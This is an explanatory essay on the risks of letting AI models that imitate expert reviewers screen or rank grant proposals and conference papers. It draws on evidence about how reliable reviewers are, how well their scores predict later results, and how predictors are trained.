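# Risks of delegating research prioritization to models that imitate expert reviewers

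## What it means to let a model of reviewers set research priorities

Research prioritization means deciding which papers, proposals or ideas get money, computing time, publication or further work. Funders, journals and conferences have long left most of it to expert reviewers, who read and score the work. A reviewer model is an AI system that tries to give the score an expert reviewer would give. Some institutions now use these models to advise their reviewers, and some use them to replace reviewers. The risk depends on how good the experts' own scores are and how much the institution lets the model decide.

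### One funder's screening model

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona, runs a biomedical funding programme for Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about 5 to 7 percent of them. Around 200 outside reviewers score the applications from 1 to 8, and some 80 applicants go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening step the foundation added to reduce the reviewers' workload. Its contractors trained three language models on the full texts of past proposals and their scores. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and the system flags the proposal for removal only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two people from earlier selection committees then look at every flagged proposal. If either has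 a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes back to full review.

In 2022 the foundation ran the models alongside the ordinary process without acting on their results. They flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the human checkers would have returned 30 of those to the pool. Of the 86 that the new process would have discarded, one won a grant in the ordinary process. Its description looked unlike those that usually succeed in the programme, and some outside reviewers had thought its impact too local. At the programme's success rate, 86 proposals chosen at random would have included four to six grant winners, so the screen did much better than chance. In 2023 the foundation used the screen to remove proposals. The models flagged 98 of 493, and the checkers confirmed 63 removals. Nobody knows how those 63 would have fared. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in a later round the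 models flagged 122 of 714 applications and the checkers reinstated 46.

Such a model enters a review process with several stages. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used for open calls by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the UK's public research funders. Individual experts score each application from 1 to 6, and applications with a low average go no further. Panel members, who each cover many applications, see the experts' scores and comments and add their own "prescores" from 0 to 10. The panel then meets, agrees a final score for each application and ranks them, without knowing where the funding cut-off will fall. Conferences review papers in a similar way, but a senior researcher called an area chair usually takes the place of the panel. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference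 ICLR (2026) decided on 13,763 submissions from 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

### Advising, removing, rewarding

A model that advises leaves the decision with a person, but advisory roles carry different amounts of authority. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* announces a project at the Open University that tests, among other roles, a language model that synthesizes the reviewers' opinions and one that acts as a third reviewer. The synthesizer has no vote, while the third reviewer has a third of the vote if the funder averages its score with two human ones. People may also defer to a recommendation they are free to ignore. The human checkers at "la Caixa" doubted that they could approach a proposal neutrally when they knew an algorithm had already discarded it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues answer that wrongly returning a proposal leads only to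 an unneeded review, while wrongly confirming a removal loses a good project, so the checkers have reason to return a proposal when in doubt. That is sensible, though in the 2022 trial both checkers agreed to discard the flagged proposal that went on to win a grant.

Triage, a first screening that removes some applications before full review, gives the model more authority. If no human checks the removals, the model alone decides which applications to reject at this stage, though reviewers still decide which of the rest to fund. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a UKRI-supported network, used AI in this way on half the proposals in a cybersecurity call. After a backlash, CRANE promised to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).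 Reviewers will catch a weak proposal that the model lets through, but the funder won't find out that the model removed a strong one unless it runs a parallel trial like the one in 2022 or sends a sample of the rejections to reviewers.

In the third use, humans don't make the individual decisions. The reviewer model filters an AI research system's ideas or supplies the reward on which that system trains. AlphaResearch (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches for new algorithms, uses the reviewer model as a filter. One language model proposes an idea. A second, trained on the abstracts and average ratings of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, predicts the rating reviewers would give it. If the predicted rating is 5.5 or lower, the system drops the idea before writing any code for it, which happens to about 30 to 40 percent of ideas.

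Yu and colleagues examined 151 ideas that the filter rejected on a geometry problem about packing circles into a square. As programs, 108 of them failed to run and 43 ran successfully, which they count as 71.5 percent accuracy. But they also give 28.9 percent as the general rate of successful execution on that problem, and 43 out of 151 is 28.5 percent. If the general rate refers to ideas that had passed the filter, which is the natural reading, rejected ideas were about as likely to run as accepted ones. Running without an error also says little about whether an idea was any good.

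Using a reviewer model as a reward has a broader effect than using it as a filter, because the reward changes the system that produces the ideas. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, in which a model trained to mimic human review scores supplies the reward for a second model that writes manuscripts. *TIGER* (2026) trains a reward model on one researcher's ratings and uses it to train an idea generator, with penalties for ideas that lack novelty, significance or coherence. Such training makes the generator produce fewer of the ideas that the reviewer model scores low, so ideas can disappear without anyone having rejected them.

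### Noise, shared bias, reliability and validity

Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary applicants. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, where there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. The other wants to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing projects for their readiness, the lack of past research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

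Suppose four proposals compete for two grants, and proposal D is the one on the small language. Three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented, so the last column can show what each project would turn out to be worth, which no real funder would know in advance.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
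| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

On A, B and C the reviewers differ by as much as two points, but their errors cancel and the average equals the merit. Such differences are noise, meaning they would average out over many reviewers. Noise does harm when there are few reviewers. Reviewer 1 alone would fund A and B, while reviewer 2 alone would fund A and C. The flip rate is the share of accepted works that a second, independent committee would reject. If each reviewer were a committee, the flip rate would be one in two.

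Proposal D has a different problem. All three reviewers score it far too low, and adding a fourth who thinks as they do would not correct the error. A shared bias is an error that most reviewers make in the same direction. A work's consensus score is the average it would get from a very large pool of reviewers, and D's might well be 2.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work rather than from who scored it. Within each row of the table, the variance is 1. Averaging three scores divides this noise variance by three, to 1/3. The four averages have a variance of 5/3, so subtracting the noise leaves 4/3 for true differences between them. One reviewer's score therefore has a reliability of (4/3) / (4/3 + 1), or 0.57, and the average of three has 0.80. With thirty reviewers per proposal, the average would have a reliability of 0.98.

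Validity is how well scores track what they are meant to measure. In the table, the correlation between average score and merit is −0.2. Funding proposals A and B yields nine points of merit, the same as picking two at random would yield on average, while funding A and D would have yielded eleven. Thirty reviewers with the same bias would also choose A and B, with more confidence.

Real funders can estimate the reliability of review scores because they have several for each proposal, but validity is much harder to estimate. Thelwall and colleagues point out that grant review has no gold standard of correct scores, because in a field with competing paradigms a score may depend on whether the proposal fits the expert's own beliefs. Later results are an imperfect substitute, since a sound idea for a vaccine may fail because of side effects nobody could foresee.

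### Trained predictors and prompted reviewers

The models at "la Caixa" and in AlphaResearch are trained predictors, fitted to past reviewers' scores. A prompted reviewer is a general language model that scores a text against given criteria without being fitted to past scores. Thelwall and colleagues tested six of these on 2,267 UKRI applications, with instructions adapted from the funders' assessment criteria. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The average of ten of its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its raw scores were also too high and too close together. In one funding call, the human scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The models saw only two sections of each application, and confidentiality rules limited the test to open models of modest size,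 so the results don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 could do.

Trained and prompted models can differ sharply on the same task. Yu and colleagues tested predictions of whether each of 100 ICLR 2025 submissions received an average rating above or below 5.5. Their trained predictor, a small model with 7 billion parameters, was right 72 percent of the time, up from 37 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5, which they only prompted, was right 53 percent of the time, close to chance, and human researchers were right 65 percent of the time. With 100 papers, luck could easily explain the trained model's lead over the humans, but probably not its lead over GPT-5.

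The faults of trained predictors and prompted reviewers also have different causes. A trained predictor can only be as good as the scores it learns from, and it needs many of them from a programme with stable criteria. The "la Caixa" Foundation could not build one for its innovation programme because past applications were too few and too varied. A prompted reviewer needs no past scores, but it has biases from its general training, and these vary between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. So a bias that researchers find in one prompted reviewer may be absent from another, or from a trained predictor, and a trained predictor may have biases that prompted reviewers lack.

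### The case for delegation

Human review is under pressure. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, and applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* reports that applications to UKRI have grown by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants has halved. This implies that the success rate is less than a third of what it was. Submissions to ICLR 2026 grew by 68 percent in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers grew by 18 percent, according to the conference's fact sheet. New reviewers also don't necessarily review well. The organizers of ICLR 2027 note that researchers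 at the very start of their careers may lack the expertise to spot common mistakes or judge novelty.

Review is also slow and labor-intensive, whereas a model can score a proposal in minutes. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites estimates that journal publication takes 9 to 18 months from submission and that reviewers worldwide spent well over 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. About a tenth of reviewers write half of the reviews. At five Elsevier journals, reviewers accepted 43.6 percent of invitations in 2010 and 30.9 percent in 2017. UKRI wants to halve its processing times by 2031 and aims for a 90-day turnaround for applicant-led bids, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

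Another argument for using a model is that it can be more consistent than reviewers, who frequently disagree about the same work. A funder can set up a model to return the same score for the same text every time. Human reviewers also miss problems. In one experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues recount, reviewers found on average two of eight serious weaknesses that the experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and 16 percent found none. Porsdam Mann and colleagues seem right to conclude that anyone judging AI tools should compare them with peer review as it performs in practice, not with an idealized version of it.

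Some of this evidence supports delegation less strongly than it appears to. The savings can be small. The 63 removals at "la Caixa" in 2023 spared reviewers about 13 percent of the proposals, and many of the human checkers doubted that the exercise was worth the foundation's resources. Several suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the screening. Triage also works best when many applications are poor, but at the funders in the 12-funder study, the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in 2025. A model would increasingly have to choose among good proposals, which reviewers themselves struggle to do. Limiting submissions is another way to manage volume. ICLR now limits how many papers an author may submit, and UKRI includes limits on demand among its reforms.

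The argument from human error has a more basic weakness when the tool is a trained predictor, because developers train it to judge as reviewers do. If reviewers miss flaws and favour the wrong work, that is a reason to want a tool that judges differently. The predictor in AlphaResearch takes only an abstract as input, so it cannot find a faulty analysis in the body of a paper. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that an algorithm that agrees closely with human reviewers may be copying their biases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that review scores may not reflect an idea's long-term scientific value or practical usefulness.

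Suppose a trained predictor returned the exact consensus score of every proposal. It would give the four in the table 5, 4, 3 and 2. The funder would have the reliability of an enormous panel at almost no cost, and no applicant would lose a grant through an unlucky draw of reviewers. Proposal D would come last every time. Whether this would be better than the few tired reviewers a proposal gets today depends on how much of their error is noise and how much of it they share.

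## How far reviewers agree with each other and with later results

The most direct way to measure how much a decision depends on the choice of reviewers is to send the same work to a second, independent group. This requires many extra reviews, so few institutions have done it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done it twice.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs copied a randomly chosen tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, who did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Both of a paper's committees recommended acceptance in 99 cases, and they disagreed on whether to accept another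 203 papers, or 23.0 percent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate, 22.7 percent, would have disagreed on 35.1 percent.

The same decisions look less consistent when measured by the flip rate. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper, a flip rate of 50.6 percent. Random decisions would have given about 77 percent. The overall disagreement rate is lower because both committees rejected most of the papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9 percent of the time.

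Outcomes were more arbitrary when selection was stricter. NeurIPS gives its most prominent slots, called orals and spotlights, to about 3 percent of papers. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these slots and agreed on three. If the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, the flip rate would have been 88.8 percent. If it had accepted the rejected papers that area chairs marked as candidates for promotion, in addition to those it did accept, the acceptance rate would have been 34.4 percent and the flip rate 42.7 percent. Chairs choose orals and spotlights partly for their broad interest, so some of the disagreement over them may be about taste. Still, some funders, including "la Caixa", are nearly as selective.

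The average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.575 before the reviewers' discussions and only slightly more, 0.586, after them. Since the committees shared only the paper, this correlation estimates the reliability of a committee's average, which is the share of variation in average scores that came from the papers. That share was slightly more than half.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair sided with the other committee. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. In some cases, one committee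 had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The experiment may overstate disagreement a little, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers of the copy with better scores.

The first NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, gave very similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 percent. The flip rate was 49 percent, and the correlation between average scores was 0.55. Because so few papers were accepted, the flip rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so the comparison does not support the common complaint that growth has made NeurIPS decisions more random.

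Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences between scores come from. They treat the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *f*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *f* is what all reviewers of the paper have in common, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *e* is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Cortes and Lawrence call *f* the paper's objective quality, but it would also include any bias the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that about half of the variation in scores is subjective once leniency is removed.

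That estimate probably overstates how much reviewers agree. If it were right, the average scores of three reviewers from each committee would correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but their model predicts 0.50 for two single reviewers, not for averages of three. Reviewers of the same paper may have moved their scores closer together in discussion, which would make them agree more than two reviewers from separate committees.

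Researchers can also estimate disagreement without duplicating reviews, although this method has the same weakness. In *The Review Lottery* (October 2026), Huang used 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang used one statistical model to separate each paper's quality from reviewer noise and another to predict decisions from scores, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years.

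Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The real committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the papers that were not withdrawn. The simulation gave 21.9 percent with four reviewers per paper, probably the usual number that year, and 24.0 percent with three. With four reviewers, it therefore understates disagreement. The test is also weak at detecting excess noise, since a version with much noisier reviewers passed it. Huang describes the headline figures as exploratory and made several important choices after seeing results. The ICLR estimate is useful as a rough extension of the NeurIPS findings to another conference, but the true disagreement may well be higher.

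### How many reviewers a grant proposal would need

If reviewers' errors are independent, the reliability of an average depends only on the number of reviewers, *n*, and the reliability of a single reviewer, *r*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives it as:

reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In the earlier example with four proposals, a single reviewer had a reliability of 0.57, and the formula gives 0.80 for three reviewers. Real reviewers are much less reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. At these values, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The gains also shrink as reviewers are added. Starting from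 0.26, three reviewers give 0.51, nine give 0.76 and twenty-seven give 0.90.

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, dated 2013 to 2024. After exclusions, their main analysis covered 89,284 reviews. The study is a registered report, meaning that referees approved the questions and methods before the analysis began. Single reviewers had reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used three to five reviewers per application on average, which raised the reliability to 0.50 to 0.65.

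They also looked for the causes of disagreement, which they measured as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the same application. On a scale from 1 to 7, the typical distance was 0.57 points. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in this distance (not in the scores themselves). Differences between applications explained 24.1 percent, and 55.2 percent was residual variation, which includes reviewers' reactions to particular applications. In a more direct calculation, adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual leniency or harshness reduced average disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. A funder therefore can't remove most of the noise by correcting harsh reviewers' scores.

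### Why some studies find no agreement at all

The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement among reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

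Discussion made panel members agree more with each other but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers and, after discussion, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A funder that sees only one panel's agreed score could easily mistake agreement within the panel for reliability.

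Critics have replied that the applications were too similar for this kind of test. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, and reliability depends on how much the applications differ as well as on how noisy the reviewers are. In the four-proposal example, suppose a researcher had only proposals A and B, whose average scores were 5 and 4. The variance of the averages would be 1/2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1/3 would leave 1/6 for true differences. A single reviewer's reliability would then be (1/6) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.14 instead of 0.57, even though the reviewers had given A and B the same scores as before.

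NIH data show the same thing on a large scale. In a random sample of 2,076 applications of all qualities, a single reviewer's preliminary score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. Among only the best-scored two-thirds of the sample, the estimated reliability fell to zero. So Pier and colleagues' result does not mean that NIH review as a whole is arbitrary.

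Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, studied proposals with a somewhat wider range of quality. They had 412 scientists review the original versions of 48 proposals for the R01, the main NIH project grant. The NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt and the other half only after revision. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, so the estimates are much more precise than those from a normal panel. Three reviewers' scores for overall impact had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. The sample still lacked the very weakest proposals, and the reviewers did not discuss their scores.

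| Setting | One reviewer | Average of the usual number | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.26 | 0.59 (about 4) | 9 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) | 8 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) | 11 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) | 14 |
| NIH, applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 (about 3) | 6 |
| NIH, 48 proposals eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.2 (3) | about 36 |

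A narrow range of scores also explains why the Foundation Dam's scores were the least reliable of the four Norwegian funders', even though its reviewers differed from each other the least. The scores were bunched so closely that even small differences between reviewers could change the ranking. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of the EU's fellowships, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Reviewers who all give strong proposals high scores may still be unable to rank them.

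The reply to Pier and colleagues offers limited reassurance to a selective funder, which has to choose within the narrow range where reliability is lowest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is a statistical effect, since two reviewers with noisy judgments will agree less often about the smaller group. Even so, a funder can rely more on reviewers to remove weak applications than to choose among strong ones.

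### Do higher scores predict better results?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, whose decisions would be consistent but bad. Something like this may happen in real reviews. The reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' study agreed most on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because a person's publications and past grants are easy to count.

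Researchers have mostly tested the validity of review scores by comparing them with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence did this for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, about seven years afterwards. They used the logarithm of the number of citations so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation with review scores was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores were almost useless for predicting which accepted papers would be influential. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

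For rejected papers, the correlation with scores was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, one of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. This is plausible and fits the evidence on agreement, but the comparison has problems. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. Authors may have improved their papers after rejection, and the untraced papers are probably not typical.

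The largest study of grants seems more favourable. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. A percentile score one standard deviation worse (about ten points higher) was associated with 18.6 percent fewer citations to the resulting publications. Some of this could reflect differences between fields and years, or reviewers rewarding applicants with strong records. So Li and Agha compared grants from the same review committee and year, and controlled for the applicant's past publications, grants, career stage and institution. The difference was still 14.8 percent. This is good evidence that the reviewers learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV.

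Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If two grants differed in productivity, the more productive one would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations at all. Grants with scores of 2 or better did receive more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 were of little use for predicting productivity.

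These two results are compatible because Li and Agha measured an average difference between groups of grants, while Fang and colleagues examined how well a score predicts the outcome of a single grant. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 18.6 percent is about 54 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09, which means scores explain a little under 1 percent of the variation. A correlation this weak is easy to detect in a sample of over 100,000 grants, but the NeurIPS sample of 414 accepted papers was too small to distinguish it from zero.

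For a funder, the size of the effect matters more than whether it is statistically significant. A small average advantage can be worth having across a budget of billions of dollars, but it does not justify much confidence that the proposal just above the funding line is better than the one just below it.

Citations are also a poor measure of merit, because they depend on how many people work on a topic and how well known the author is. Li and Agha adjusted for many signs of prestige, but no list of controls can capture all of them. Proposal D from the earlier example, the project on a language with few speakers, might succeed completely and still receive few citations because few researchers study that language. A funder that checked its scores against citations would conclude that the reviewers had been right to rank it last. Similarly, if reviewers undervalue novel work and other researchers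 are slow to cite it, the low scores will match the low citation counts, and this agreement will look like evidence that the scores are valid.

A sample of only funded projects also can't show how many good projects the funder rejected. Li and Agha had a good reason to use one, because a grant itself makes a researcher more productive, and comparing funded with unfunded applicants would mix up the effect of the money with the skill of the reviewers. Among the roughly 1 percent of grants that the NIH funded despite percentile scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. This is a small hint about the rejected projects, but programme officers had picked these grants as exceptions, so they are not representative of other poorly scored applications.

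The studies also provide limited evidence about weak proposals because they cover only funded work. The NIH results come almost entirely from applications that reviewers liked, so if reviewers are best at spotting serious flaws, the results would miss most of that skill. The evidence supports using scores to screen out weak work more than using them to rank good work. However, the evidence for screening comes largely from agreement between reviewers, who could agree to reject something valuable.

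### When disagreement is useful

Some of what these studies count as noise is knowledge that only one reviewer has. If only one of four reviewers finds an error in a proof, that reviewer's low score looks like an outlier, and the average will be too high. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 percent more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members, although they had expected less. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ, but funders may also send them the most complex applications. Disagreement was about 6 percent lower when reviews were more thorough.

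People can also weigh the same qualities differently. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. The co-authors knew the work well, so ignorance of it can hardly explain the disagreement. One may have cared more about originality and another about rigour. Adding reviewers would make the average of such preferences more stable, but it would not make that average a more correct answer to which quality matters more. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring these qualities separately and letting the programme committee decide how to combine them.

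One argument is that reviewers' mistakes do less harm when different reviewers make different ones. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues, where other reviewers judged them. Resubmitting helps authors whose first reviewers had an unusual objection much more than it helps authors whose work most reviewers undervalue for the same reason.

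## How models are built to predict reviewers' scores, and how well they do

A trained predictor needs a large record of past submissions and the scores they received. Most funders keep theirs confidential, so published work relies heavily on ICLR, which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. According to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, so a predictor trained on the whole record learns mostly from recent reviewers.

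### Labels, inputs and losses

Developers first choose a label, the value the model learns to predict. It can be the average score, the final decision, or which of two papers scored higher. The final decision doesn't show how close a paper was to the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30 percent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed a rating by one level. Many papers with nearly the same average rating therefore get opposite labels.

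The label also determines which papers the model can learn from. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counts 18,789 ICLR 2026 submissions with ratings, of which authors withdrew 5,063 before a decision. A model that predicts decisions has to leave out the withdrawn papers, which are probably weaker than average because authors often withdraw after poor reviews.

A model can predict review scores from the full paper, the abstract or only the idea. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from abstracts and from ideas on ICLR papers. The model picked the higher-scoring of two papers 59.4 percent of the time from titles and abstracts, and 57.1 percent of the time from a short statement of the research hypothesis. With titles and abstracts, it relied partly on reported results, such as a speedup over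 existing systems. Proposals have no results, so a model trained on the abstracts of finished papers loses some of its evidence when it judges them.

To fit the model, developers adjust it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Let *p*(*i*) be the predicted score of paper *i* and *s*(*i*) the reviewers' average. Hoepner and colleagues use one loss for predicting scores and another for predicting preferences:

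score loss = |*p*(*i*) − *s*(*i*)|

preference loss = −ln σ(*p*(*i*) − *p*(*j*)), where reviewers preferred *i* to *j*

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between two predictions into a probability that the first paper is preferred.

In the earlier example, reviewers gave proposals A and D average scores of 5 and 2. Suppose the untrained model predicts 3 for A and 4 for D. The score loss is 2 for each proposal. A's predicted score minus D's is −1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.27 of being preferred, and the preference loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If training moves the predictions to 4 for A and 3 for D, each score loss falls to 1 and the preference loss falls to 0.31. Both losses improve even though the model now ranks A above D, which had the greater merit.

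The preference loss depends only on the gap between the two predicted scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. A model trained this way can therefore rank proposals, but its scores don't show whether any of them is good enough to fund. The method also lets developers combine scores from reviewers who use the scale differently, as long as they compare papers within the same conference or funding call.

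The last step is to test the model on papers it has not seen. These can be a random sample from the training years, but a sample from a later year is a harder test and closer to real use, because topics and reviewers will have changed.

### Predictors trained on conference reviews

Early predictors used mostly surface features. In 2021 one group trained a small neural network on about 3,300 papers from three conferences, using word frequencies, readability formulas, length and file size. Its median error on ICLR average scores was 0.79 points out of 10, which is less impressive than it sounds because most scores lay close together. An early version predicted higher scores for papers whose text contained certain first names.

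*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) fitted a simple statistical model to surface features such as the numbers of words, references and figures. The model correctly predicted 61.1 percent of decisions on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected ICLR papers. Paper length was the strongest sign of acceptance. Because such a simple model can reach 61 percent, that figure is a more useful baseline than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

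Later designs use language models to represent the text. Hoepner and colleagues use an existing model to convert a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, then train a small network to predict the review score from them. On a sample of ICLR 2024 papers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the average review score. Sakana AI's reviewer, a language model prompted to review papers, reached 0.16, and a single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.41 with the other reviewers' average score. Other developers fine-tune a whole language model, which means training it further on examples of the task. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* describes OpenReviewer, which learned to write full reviews from 79,000 expert reviews.

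PaperScorer is the most carefully tested of these predictors. Konan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to answer "Accept" or "Reject", and used the probability of "Accept" as the paper's score. The best version, which reads images of the pages, classified 68.3 percent of ICLR papers correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for the best prompted model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The correlation between its scores and reviewers' average ratings was 0.48, while the larger prompted systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had correlations of 0.36 to 0.44. Smaller and larger versions of PaperScorer did about equally well, but more training data improved the results.

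It is unclear what PaperScorer responds to. When Konan and colleagues shrank all the pages of a paper into a single image, the share of text that the underlying model could read fell from about 80 to 30 percent, but PaperScorer's accuracy dropped by only 2.2 points. They conjecture that it judges papers partly by their overall look. If they are right, much of its accuracy comes from judging appearance, which a funder would not want to reward.

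Accuracy also varies widely between papers. PaperScorer does well on the papers that reviewers rated highest and lowest, but every model that Konan and colleagues tested was close to chance on those in the middle. PaperScorer's confidence does help indicate which predictions are right. It was at least 70 percent confident about roughly a third of ICLR papers, and nearly 80 percent of those predictions were right. A funder could act on the confident predictions and send the other papers to reviewers.

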